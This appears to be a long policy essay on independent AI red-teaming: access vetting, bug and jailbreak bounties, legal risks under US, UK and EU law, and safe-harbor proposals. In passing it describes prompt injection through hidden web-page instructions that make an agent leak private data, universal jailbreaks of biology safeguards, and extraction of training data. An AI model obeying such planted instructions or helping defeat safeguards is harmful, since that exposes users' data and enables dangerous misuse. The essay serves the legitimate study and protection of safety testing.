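Anthropic decides who gets access, though it reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Individuals have to show government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Participants generally have to let Anthropic retain their data so it can monitor misuse. Anyone it rejects can apply again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence, but they are asking the same company again rather than appealing to someone else. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

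This is still a big improvement on the access programs of early 2024. Longpre and colleagues found that applicants often never learned that a company had rejected them, and that researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. Anthropic now publishes what it looks for in applications and how long a decision should take. It prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, which leaves less room for favoritism.

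The program also partly addresses Moussouris's complaint that most of the organizations in greatest need of help would never qualify for Mythos 5. An independent researcher on an ordinary paid plan can now apply to use a newer Mythos model for defensive work.

The exclusion of individuals is harder to defend. Someone working alone can't apply for Red Team Access, however skilled they are, but a small company can if it has two certified testers, has existed for at least a year and can show some evidence of recent client work. Anthropic has a reasonable case for the difference, because an organization can supervise its staff and has more to lose. But registering a company doesn't make its testers careful, and a lone researcher with a long public record of responsible reports may be the safer choice.

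Vetting also excludes people who won't identify themselves. If the pseudonymous Pliny had to show a passport, Anthropic would learn Pliny's real name, though the public wouldn't have to. Some testers have good reasons to hide their identity from a company they criticize, but Anthropic has equally good reasons not to give a hacking tool to a stranger.

The program's main drawback for independent testers of AI is that it covers only the use of Claude to test other software. Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full, so verification doesn't give a user permission to try to get biological weapons instructions out of Claude. A guard's license is limited in much the same way, since it lets the holder protect a building but not investigate its owner.

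### What bounties pay for

A bug bounty pays some people to help a company that might otherwise ban them. The company decides which flaws count and how much to pay for them. Most bounties that anyone can enter are for software flaws, and so is the largest recent reward. OpenAI now pays nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical software flaws, according to Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*.

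Bounty programs usually exclude jailbreaks. Anthropic's public bounty, under the policy it published on HackerOne in May 2026, covers the company's infrastructure and code but not jailbreaks, harmful answers or invented facts. Testers can report those to a separate email address. Google's reward program for AI flaws also excluded jailbreaks when it opened in October 2025, and asked users to report problems with a model's answers through the product. Meta's 2024 rules for Llama 2 covered privacy and security problems, including the extraction of training data, so a finding like the one Nasr, Carlini and colleagues made about ChatGPT might have qualified.

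In March, OpenAI (2026) started a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that aren't traditional security flaws. It focuses mainly on AI agents. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a web page that make someone's agent leak their private information. This kind of attack qualifies only if it works at least half the time. The threshold makes reports easy to check, but it excludes an attack that works 40% of the time, which would still hijack about 400 of every 1,000 agents that visited the page.

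The same program pays outsiders who find ways to evade OpenAI's bans, which helps the company enforce them. This is sensible if most banned users are criminals, but it would also make it harder for a tester banned by mistake to return.

Jailbreaks are out of scope there as well. Companies mostly pay for them in separate programs, which have gradually become more generous.

| Program | Who could take part | Task | Top reward |
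| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2024 | People it invited | A new universal jailbreak of an unreleased safeguard | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | The public | One jailbreak that passes eight levels | $20,000 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | People it invited | A universal jailbreak of an unreleased safeguard | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | People it invited or accepted | One prompt that gets answers to ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 |
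| OpenAI, April 2026 | People it invited or accepted | One prompt that gets answers to five biology questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, since July 2026 | People it accepted | A universal jailbreak that defeats a set biology challenge | $50,000 |

Anthropic's 2024 program and the one for its next set of safeguards let participants attack a defense before its release. A company can fix a flaw much more cheaply then, before any user is exposed to it.

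In July 2026, Anthropic announced its HackerOne program for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 without stating what it would pay, whether testers could publish, or how soon it would respond. A tester would want to know all three before spending a month on the work.

### Pay, scope and repair

Bounties have some advantages. The tester knows in advance what the company wants, and doesn't have to choose between working for free and selling the jailbreak to criminals. The company gets a report it can reproduce. Under its public bounty, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, which is far better than the automated reply Barton-Cooper got from xAI. Anthropic also promises prompt action but sets no deadline for a fix, so there is better evidence that bounties get a company's attention than that they lead to faster fixes.

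Anthropic's February 2025 challenge is the best publicly documented jailbreak bounty. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part and four teams shared $55,000. All four teams passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, one with a borderline universal jailbreak, and two with several jailbreaks each. Anthropic learned that its defense could fail completely and that most attackers did not succeed.

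Most of those people also earned nothing. The Decoder reported an estimated 3,700 hours of total effort, so the prize money averages about $15 an hour. Anthropic paid only for successes, though the failed attempts were valuable to it as evidence that the classifiers were hard to beat. Some participants surely enjoyed the challenge or wanted the recognition, but people who need a reliable income can't afford to work this way, which affects who does the testing.

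A larger prize attracts testers only if their odds of winning it are good enough. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000. If searching for a jailbreak in OpenAI's biology challenge costs that much, a tester needs at least a 28% chance of winning the $50,000 prize to break even. With the old $25,000 reward, they would have needed a 56% chance. A company could attract more cautious testers by paying a fixed fee for a planned set of attempts and a bonus for a success. The fee would also pay testers for finding that a safeguard held.

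A company's rewards may also reflect whose risks it takes most seriously. OpenAI's top payment for a security flaw is more than three times what it pays for a universal biology jailbreak. A severe security flaw can expose the company's own systems and customers, while a biology jailbreak mainly endangers everyone else. Shearing and Stenning would probably have expected this gap. It doesn't prove that OpenAI cares less about biological weapons, because the price of a flaw also depends on how rare it is and what criminals would pay for it.

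### The company picks the questions

Much of the best independent testing would not have earned a bounty. Anthropic's public program excludes invented facts, so the Institute for Strategic Dialogue couldn't have claimed a reward for finding that Claude gave voters the wrong Arizona deadline. OpenAI might have paid, because its safety program considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and the company can take a specific step to fix them. A gap between English and Spanish answers would be less likely to qualify, because no single step would fix it.

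A company can hardly offer bounties for problems it hasn't thought of, and it has little reason to pay people to look for problems it would prefer not to find, such as copied artwork. Bounties therefore work best on questions the company already wants answered, and they can't replace testers who choose their own questions.

### Secrecy

In Shearing and Stenning's example, an employer fires an employee who steals and avoids a trial. A bounty can work as a similar private settlement, in which the company pays the tester to keep quiet.

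OpenAI's biology programs are the clearest case. In the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, a nondisclosure agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. OpenAI had used the same terms for GPT-5 the year before. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent, again with a nondisclosure agreement, and doubled the reward, but did not say how many people had taken part or whether anyone had won.

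Keeping the prompts and answers secret is easy to justify, since publishing a working jailbreak for biological weapons could help someone build one, but it is much harder to justify keeping the findings secret. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a statement such as "three of 60 participants succeeded, and OpenAI has fixed two of the jailbreaks," while the public would learn how well the safeguards work. HackerOne published that kind of result for Anthropic's challenge, apparently without causing any harm.

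Anthropic's public bounty is more open in principle. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and will never try to stop them from reporting a similar flaw to another company. But testers must not reveal even that a flaw exists until they have Anthropic's written confirmation, and the policy sets no deadline for the company to reply. Coordinated disclosure normally gives testers a deadline they can cite. Without one, Anthropic could delay publication by not answering, though there is no evidence that it has done so.

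Some testers won't accept these conditions. The hacker collective BT6, for example, declines work if it can't publish the data. Programs that require secrecy will therefore tend to attract people who care more about money or access, and lose some of those who care most about informing the public.

### Why open programs are closing

Companies sometimes pause bounties or make them partly private because of a flood of AI-generated reports, rather than to control critics. Google froze part of its bounty for open-source software in October 2026 for this reason, according to Arntz (2026), *Google pauses open source bug bounty program after rise in AI submissions*. GitHub had the same problem and split its bounty into a public and a private program, according to Hale's July article, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (2026).

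In a private program, staff save time because they already know who sends good reports. But newcomers can't build a reputation if nobody reads their first report. Anthropic's public bounty instead requires a working demonstration from everyone, and Anthropic rejects unproven reports from AI systems or automatic scanners. This is fairer to unknown testers, although someone still has to check whether the demonstration works.

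### Who could supervise

Companies now make almost all decisions about bans, vetted access and bounties themselves. There are at least three alternatives, and log4j's ban is a useful test of them because OpenAI has admitted that the ban was wrong.

OpenAI took 11 days to correct its own mistake, though it had the logs and could have corrected it faster than anyone else. But a company is least reliable as a judge when the tester has embarrassed it, and Midjourney's repeated suspensions of Southen suggest that an internal appeal may do little to help in such cases.

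A platform such as HackerOne deals with many companies and testers, so it can spot a company that treats testers badly. It also has a reputation to protect among testers, who could take their reports elsewhere. But the companies are its customers. Anthropic posts its policy on HackerOne's website but keeps "final and sole discretion" over whether a tester acted in good faith. HackerOne also couldn't have restored log4j's account, because the ban had nothing to do with a bounty.

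A professional body could have vouched for log4j. Anthropic already accepts accreditation from CREST, an industry body for security testing, as evidence for Red Team Access. A similar body for AI testers could check people once, so they wouldn't have to send a passport to every company, and it could expel members who published dangerous material. It could also keep testers' real names on file without sharing them with the companies, which might suit someone like Pliny.

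Evidence from other occupations is a reason not to expect too much from licensing. A White House review, *Occupational Licensing* (2015), found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only two of the 12 studies it examined. Those studies covered many occupations, so they don't settle whether licensing improves private security. But they suggest that licensing often keeps people out without making those who get in any better. Hobbyists and academics from other fields would be the most likely to be shut out of AI testing, and they find some of the flaws that specialists miss.

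Licensing can also target the wrong party. Britain licenses individual security guards, but not the companies that employ them. After the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, a public inquiry criticized the venue's security and recommended that the government consider licensing the companies as well. AI companies are similarly building ways to vet testers, but nobody checks how the companies handle flags and appeals.

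Only the state could have compelled OpenAI to give log4j a proper reason and an outside appeal. State oversight of this kind is close to what Loader and Walker have in mind, because companies would still do the daily policing, but under public rules. The danger is that a government has its own interests, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. An official who could decide which testers keep their accounts might favor those who embarrass a company the official wants embarrassed. An independent tribunal or regulator would be safer than a ministry, especially if it could only review companies' decisions and not choose the testers.

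Any of these supervisors would need figures that companies don't normally publish: how many accounts they close for suspected misuse, how many users appeal, how many get their accounts back and how long appeals take. People could then tell whether 11 days is the normal wait or a shorter one given to somebody with an audience.

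## What the law allows and punishes

A company can close a tester's account on its own, but only a court can order the tester to pay money or go to jail. The court's decision would depend on how the tester got the result. Dana, a hypothetical tester who lives in California, goes a step further each month.

| What Dana does | US law most likely to apply | How settled the answer is |
| --- | --- | --- |
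| Prompts a public chatbot within its terms | None | Lawful |
| Jailbreaks it against its terms | Contract | Probably a breach, probably not a crime |
| Opens a second account after a ban | Contract and computer-crime law | Unsettled |
| Gets the chatbot to reveal strangers' personal data | Computer-crime law | Unsettled |
| Enters the company's server with someone else's password | Computer-crime law | A crime, though prosecutors may decline to charge it |
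| Generates realistic sexual images of children | Child-pornography and obscenity law | A crime, with no exemption for research |

### Jailbreaking a chatbot

The main US computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), forbids people to obtain information from a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding the access they have. Companies and some prosecutors used to argue that anyone who broke a website's terms exceeded their access, which would have made Dana's first jailbreak a crime.

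The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a license plate in a police database that he could use for work. The justices held, six to three, that he had not violated the CFAA, because he had access to that information whatever his reason for wanting it. The majority described this as a "gates-up-or-down" test, in which a person either may enter a part of the computer or may not.

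Anyone can open an account with the chatbot, so its gates are up for Dana. But the Court left open whether a gate has to be technical or can be a written rule. A developer could also argue that a safety classifier is a technical gate and that a jailbreak bypasses it. Dana would answer that the classifier screens requests rather than deciding who may use the model, and that she has permission to use it. Her argument looks better, but US courts don't appear to have decided a case like hers.

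In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, even when it violates the CFAA. The policy also rules out most charges that rest only on violating terms of service. But the department can withdraw the policy, and it doesn't bind companies or state prosecutors. In 2021, Missouri's governor called for the prosecution of a reporter who had found teachers' Social Security numbers in the source code of a state web page. The local prosecutor took four months to decide against charges.

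The policy also covers only security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that testers also look for discrimination, false answers and fake intimate images, which may not count as security flaws. In October 2024, the department was revising its guidance on vulnerability reporting to encourage AI red-teaming, according to Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming*. Such guidance helps organizations set up reporting programs, so it would do little for Dana if the developer didn't want one.

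A developer could more easily sue Dana for breach of contract. LinkedIn spent years fighting hiQ, a company that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. In 2022, an appeals court held that hiQ probably hadn't violated the CFAA, but a lower court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

hiQ was running a business on LinkedIn's data, whereas Dana's jailbreak may cost the developer nothing but embarrassment. Courts don't readily award damages for that. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the nonprofit that later counted Grok's images, for collecting posts in breach of X's terms. X wanted compensation for advertising it lost after the group published its research. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed.

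Dana also has some protection when she publishes. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard contract terms that stop customers from publishing reviews or assessments of a product, but it doesn't give her a right to jailbreak the product.

### A second account after a ban

The developer bans Dana, and she signs up again with another email address. This is legally riskier than the jailbreak, because the developer has now told her personally to stay out.

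In 2016, a federal appeals court ruled against Power Ventures, a startup that kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter and tried to block it. The court said that breaking Facebook's terms alone would not have violated the CFAA, but continuing after Facebook withdrew permission did. Under the Justice Department's policy, a clear written notice likewise ends a person's authorization.

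An automated email that closes one account may not make it clear that Dana is barred from the product for good. The *Power Ventures* ruling is also older than *Van Buren*. But if she receives a lawyer's letter that names her and forbids all further access, she would be unwise to open another account.

### Copyright law and the missing exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. A court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, even if the copyright owner can't prove a loss. If every jailbreak prompt counted as one act, 1,000 prompts would cost Dana at least $200,000.

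Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from the ban on bypassing digital locks, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, head of the Copyright Office. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for an exemption for "trustworthiness" research on AI systems, which would have let them bypass the locks to look for bias and harmful answers. The Justice Department and members of Congress had written to the Office calling for specific legal protections for AI research. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that the exemption was refused.

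Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Register Shira Perlmutter concluded the researchers' difficulties "arise from third-party control of online platforms", not from section 1201. An exemption wouldn't stop a company from closing Dana's account. Perlmutter suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to act. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the government on telecommunications policy, disagreed and would have supported an exemption similar to the existing one for security research.

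The Office also found too little evidence that section 1201 was deterring researchers, as HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* explains. The Office concluded that three common techniques don't violate the section on their own: using jailbreak prompts, opening new accounts after a ban, and getting around limits on how fast a user can send requests. Dana has done the first two, so the refusal was in some ways good news for her.

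The Office's decision still protects researchers less than an exemption would, because an exemption is a binding regulation, while a court can disagree with the Office's reading of the law. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy adds that section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption to study an AI system for reasons other than security. Dana, for example, couldn't rely on the decision if she wanted to break the encryption on a model installed on her own phone to check it for racial bias.

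Companies also keep trying to apply section 1201 in new ways. Reddit is using it to sue the data-collection company SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity. Stoltz (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues in *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge* that the suit threatens researchers and journalists who analyze large amounts of material from the open web. Neither defendant was testing an AI system for flaws, but a win for Reddit could encourage other companies to treat ordinary technical barriers as digital locks.

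Petitions for the next round were due on August 24, 2026, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) announces that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair, which needs a full review. Gayed's *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (2026) reports that the security research exemption is among those set for renewal.

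The Office received 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions and grouped them into ten classes. Gayed mentions six, including captioning, repair and removing tracking software from smart TVs. None of the six concerns AI testing, though one of the other four could. The first comments are due on December 7, 2026, and the exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. If nobody asked for an AI-research exemption this time, testers will probably have to wait until 2030 for another chance. After the previous round, NTIA complained that a three-year cycle is slow for a matter of "vital national importance".

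Gayed also quotes the Office confirming that an existing exemption lets researchers break digital locks to compile data for training AI models. The exemption applies only to researchers at nonprofit institutions and has other limits. A university researcher can therefore have a formal exemption for building a training set but have only a favorable legal opinion to rely on when jailbreaking the finished model.

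### Personal data

Dana now gets the chatbot to output strangers' phone numbers, as researchers did with ChatGPT in 2023. The United States has no general federal privacy law that forbids this, and state privacy laws mostly apply to businesses. If the numbers came from public web pages in the training data, a CFAA case against her would be weak.

Other customers' conversations are different, because the company never gave her access to them. But suppose an AI agent that can read those conversations gives her one when she asks. The company's own software has then given her access that the company meant to deny.

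In a case that raised a similar question, Andrew Auernheimer received a 41-month prison sentence in 2013 for helping collect about 114,000 iPad owners' email addresses from an AT&T server. The server returned an address to anybody who sent a matching ID number. An appeals court threw out the conviction a year later because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state, without deciding whether collecting the addresses was a crime.

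European law depends less on how Dana got the data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires anyone who collects personal data for more than purely private purposes to have a legal basis, with exceptions for research and journalism that vary by country. In Britain, knowingly obtaining personal data without the consent of the organization that controls it is an offence punishable by a fine. A tester can argue that the act was justified in the public interest, a defence that British computer-crime law has traditionally lacked.

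### Entering a server

Using someone else's password to enter the company's server is the clearest CFAA violation on the list. But the Justice Department's policy may protect Dana better here than in a test for political bias, because a stolen password is plainly a security problem. To qualify, she would have to enter only to test or fix the flaw, avoid harming anyone, and use what she learned mainly to improve security. The policy wouldn't cover her if she demanded money to keep quiet.

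European courts have punished people for unauthorized testing even when they did little damage. Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, donated to a tsunami appeal, then worried that the website was fake and typed a command into the address bar to check it. In 2005, a London court convicted him, fined him £400 and ordered him to pay £600 in costs. In January 2024, a German court fined a programmer €3,000 for using a password he had found in a company's software to open a database holding about 700,000 shoppers' details.

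Cuthbert's offence was unauthorized access under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. It carries up to two years in prison and covers any access that the person knows the owner hasn't permitted, even if it does no damage. The act might even cover Dana's jailbreak, if a court decided that the developer's permission to use the chatbot didn't extend to attacking it. In a 2006 case about a teenager who sent his former employer some five million emails, the High Court held that a company's implied consent to receive email doesn't cover messages meant to disrupt its system. The comparison is loose because a jailbreak disrupts nothing, but British testers have no equivalent of *Van Buren* to rely on.

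Security companies have campaigned for years for a legal defence for good-faith research. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on one, with safeguards, for experts who find and share vulnerabilities. Until such a defence is in force, testers depend on prosecutors' discretion. A defence written for security experts could still leave out someone who looks for biased or false answers.

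EU countries must criminalize access to computer systems "without right" that gets past a security measure, at least in cases that aren't minor, but each country can decide how to treat researchers. Belgium has protected people who report flaws to its national cybersecurity center since 2023, provided they do no more than necessary to prove the flaw. Portugal adopted a similar exemption in December 2025. Both are meant for vulnerabilities in computer systems, and neither is likely to cover a chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

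### Illegal images

Dana's good intentions help her least at the last step, testing whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children. US law forbids possessing a computer-generated image that is indistinguishable from one of a real child engaged in sexually explicit conduct. A separate law covers obscene images of children, including drawings. Neither law exempts research, so she risks prosecution if she runs the test.

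Someone who possesses fewer than three such images has a defence to the possession charge if they promptly destroy them or report them to the police, without showing them to anyone else. This could help a tester who gets such an image by accident, but not a tester who runs hundreds of prompts to measure a failure rate.

The law is less settled for obscene images that show no real child. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge against a man accused of possessing such images, made with AI, at home, relying on a 1969 Supreme Court decision about private possession of obscene material. The judge let the charges for producing and distributing images stand, and the government appealed. The dismissal wouldn't protect a tester, who has to produce an image before possessing it.

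Under British law, a person can defend possessing an indecent image of a child by showing a legitimate reason. That defence doesn't apply to making one, and courts have treated even downloading an image as making it. AI developers face the same law, so a company may commit a crime if it checks before release whether its own model can produce such images.

The British government proposed a solution in November 2025, in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. Ministers would be able to authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce abuse images, under conditions on security and testers' welfare. The plan also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. It wouldn't help Dana, because the defence would cover only testers the government had authorized. That restriction is easier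 to justify here than anywhere else on the list, because a careless tester could create and leak this material.

Outsiders can investigate some of the risk without making any images. In 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, a huge public dataset used to train image generators, by comparing digital fingerprints of its images with those of known abuse material. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can lawfully view such material, helped verify about 1,000 images, so Stanford's researchers didn't have to look at them.

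### Protection for outside evaluators in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

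Under that chapter, companies give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They don't have to do so for a model that is about as safe as one already assessed. They also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing or publishing. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by no more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. Anthropic's public bug bounty sets no limit on how long publication can be delayed.

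This is the closest thing to official protection specifically for AI testers, but the company chooses the evaluators, using criteria it publishes. Dana would have to apply and be accepted. The promise doesn't protect an unselected tester like Pliny, or somebody investigating false voting information if the company doesn't consider that a serious enough risk. The code also can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges.

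People who study what an AI system posts on a large social network can use a different law, the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the biggest platforms to let qualifying researchers use publicly available data. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its terms and procedures obstructed such research. A group that met the law's conditions could therefore have a right to collect Grok's public images even if X's terms forbade it.

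### Lawsuits and fear of lawsuits

No AI company appears to have publicly sued a good-faith tester over a jailbreak, and no prosecutor appears to have charged one. The cases against Cuthbert and the German programmer were about entering computer systems, and the case against the Center for Countering Digital Hate was about collecting social media posts. OpenAI accused The New York Times of hacking while defending itself against the newspaper's lawsuit.

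Microsoft has sued people who got around an AI system's safeguards, though they weren't good-faith testers. In December 2024, it sued members of a group that it accused of using stolen customer keys to reach its Azure OpenAI service and selling others the means to make harmful images. Microsoft sued under both the CFAA and section 1201, two months after the Copyright Office published its decision. The stolen keys make the case much more like Dana's fifth step than her second.

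Testers may have reason to worry even though lawsuits are lacking. A company can close an account in seconds, while a lawsuit costs money and draws attention to the flaw. A threat may also be enough to stop research. In a 2021 case that didn't involve a chatbot, the German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch ended a study of Instagram's algorithm that used data volunteers had donated from their feeds, saying that Facebook had threatened it. Facebook denied threatening to sue.

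The evidence that legal risk deters AI researchers is mostly testimony. In a letter to the Copyright Office, the Hacking Policy Council (2024), a group that lobbies for legal protection of security research, cited an academic paper describing the "chilling effect" of possible liability on AI safety researchers. Boucher, who tests AI systems independently, told the Office that the lack of a clear safe harbor discourages this work. These people know their own reasons, but they were also asking for an exemption, and Boucher had kept testing anyway.

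Surveys suggest that fear of legal action is common among security researchers. In a 2016 survey that NTIA helped organize, 60% of researchers said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a company to disclose a flaw. This finding is about reporting flaws, not testing for them. Fear of the law could lead some researchers to publish anonymously and others to say nothing.

Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers worry about losing their accounts as well as about being sued, and the Copyright Office based its refusal on the difference between the two. A promise not to sue, like the standard terms HackerOne (2026) wrote for companies to adopt, removes only the worry about lawsuits. Losing the account may matter more to a researcher who needs it to finish a study.

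## Safe harbors and shared flaw reports

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed two promises AI companies could make to independent testers. A legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue good-faith testers who follow specified conditions. A technical safe harbor is a promise not to close their accounts, or to restore them through a fair appeal.

Software companies already offered legal safe harbors, but mostly for security research. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University had also proposed one for people who study social media. Longpre's team wanted AI companies to protect research into any behavior that their usage policies forbid, such as jailbreaks, hate speech and misinformation. HackerOne and a proposal to Congress have since built on the team's work.

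### What the company and the tester promise

Under the proposed legal safe harbor, the company says it will not sue or threaten to sue anyone who follows its disclosure rules. It gives up claims under section 1201 of the DMCA, treats the testing as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and waives any terms of service that would forbid it. If someone else sues the tester, the company will make it known that the tester acted in good faith.

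The technical promise is weaker, because the company commits only to "all reasonable efforts" to avoid penalizing the accounts of good-faith researchers. This limit is probably unavoidable when software flags accounts automatically. The company also promises not to restrict research on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests, to offer an appeal, and to reinstate researchers it has wrongly penalized.

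In return, testers have to stay within the systems the company has put in scope, avoid disrupting them, and report flaws promptly. They also have to keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if publishing them would be illegal. If they come across other people's data, they have to stop testing, report it immediately and delete every copy.

The rule about data, read strictly, would have limited one of the best-known studies in the field. In 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce its training data and collected thousands of matches. Under the rule, they should have stopped at the first stranger's phone number. They could then have shown that ChatGPT leaks personal data, but not how much. A company that wanted to allow such a study would have to agree to an exception beforehand.

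Longpre and colleagues' most important condition for a legal safe harbor is that the company must not be the only judge of a tester's good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that judgment for themselves, and Anthropic still did in its public bounty policy in May 2026. If a company broke its promise not to sue, a court could decide whether the tester had followed the rules. Account closures rarely get to court, so the technical safe harbor needs some other judge.

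### Restoring a suspended account

AI companies could let universities, nonprofits or government bodies approve researchers. Each organization would get its own access keys from the company and answer for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan had already acted as this kind of intermediary for outside researchers who wanted to use Meta's social media data.

Under the other option, preregistration, a researcher first files a form with their name, institution, access key, timeline and the forbidden topics they plan to test. If the company's software later flags the account, staff look for a form and can suspend the account if there is none. If there is one, they check whether the researcher belongs to a recognized institution, whether the flagged requests fit the plan, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules. The company can still suspend an account that passes these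 checks, but it must give the institution its reasons. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and should get an answer within a reasonable time, such as 30 days.

Thirty days is slow for an appeal. OpenAI restored log4j's account in 11 days without any such scheme. If a company suspended someone who was checking chatbots' voting answers in mid-October, a 30-day appeal would end after the election.

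The check on institutions would also exclude some of the people who most need an appeal. Reid Southen, the artist whose account Midjourney kept suspending, is one of the paper's 23 authors and the only one listed without an institution. Under this scheme, Midjourney could have refused him an exemption for that reason alone. The legal safe harbor avoids the problem because it depends only on what testers do.

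Requiring credentials can sharply narrow legal protection for researchers. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure project disclose.io, reported in June that Britain's planned legal defence for security researchers would cover only British nationals with a particular professional accreditation. About 300 of the country's 69,600 cybersecurity professionals (0.4%) have it. The CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for a defence, wants courts to consider conduct instead, including the tester's intent and competence and whether the benefits outweighed the harm.

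### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

Before Longpre's paper was published, OpenAI read an early draft and then extended the safe harbor in its terms to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". It did not make entirely clear what those phrases cover.

In January 2026, HackerOne published a more general version, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, for its customers to adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support testers if someone else takes legal action over authorized research. HackerOne's Gold Standard Safe Harbor, from 2022, covers security research on ordinary software. The new one also covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards or get unintended answers out of it, which includes jailbreaks.

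In its guide for customers, HackerOne agrees with Longpre's team that a company shouldn't decide alone whether someone acted in good faith. It says the company and the tester should try to agree and, if they can't, look to best practices in the field, but it doesn't name anyone who could settle the matter. It also says a company can't retroactively withdraw protection from research that was already covered.

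Adopting the safe harbor doesn't change what a program allows people to test. A company could display HackerOne's badge and still list no AI system in scope. HackerOne's listed promises also don't include restoring a suspended account, although a company that had exempted a tester from its terms would have a weaker excuse for closing that tester's account.

Another gap is that the safe harbor covers only AI systems the company owns or controls. Suppose an airline adopts it for a customer-service chatbot that runs on a model rented from an AI developer. The airline can promise not to sue a tester who jailbreaks the chatbot, but it can't make that promise for the developer, whose usage policy the tester may also have broken. HackerOne's announcement named Lufthansa, Uber, General Motors and Goldman Sachs among its customers, and such companies may often be in the airline's position.

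Neither the announcement nor the guide names an AI developer that has adopted the safe harbor. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but it claims sole discretion to decide what counts as good faith, which conflicts with HackerOne's advice. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI hadn't responded to a request for comment, and that both generally control outside security research more tightly.

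The older safe harbor's record suggests that companies could be slow to adopt the AI version. In May 2026, pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found the older one in 171 of the 590 programs it could see (29%), about four years after HackerOne introduced it. Some of the other programs may have written their own version, and outsiders can't check the count because pwnkit, which makes a security-testing tool, keeps the data private. HackerOne now turns on the older safe harbor by default for new programs, but companies must opt in to the AI version.

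Public rankings could put some pressure on developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) checks whether each developer discloses its policy on legal action against outside evaluators who act in good faith. Under that wording, a company gets credit for disclosing a policy even if it offers testers very little.

### A law instead of a promise

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) write in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that several companies have said they won't change their policies until the government requires it. In the memo, published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, they asked Congress to intervene. By then, more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter supporting a safe harbor.

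The memo's first request was to broaden a bug bounty. Congress had already told the Defense Department to set one up for the AI models it uses, but only for security flaws. Klyman and colleagues drafted an amendment that would add "unsafe model behaviors". The change would help testers only with models that the department was adopting.

The second request was for a legal safe harbor. The proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would protect research on social media platforms, and Klyman and colleagues wanted Congress to extend that protection to generative AI. They also wanted large AI platforms to share data with researchers. The memo includes draft wording for the bounty but not for the safe harbor, so it leaves open the hardest questions, such as who would qualify and whether a company could still close a tester's account.

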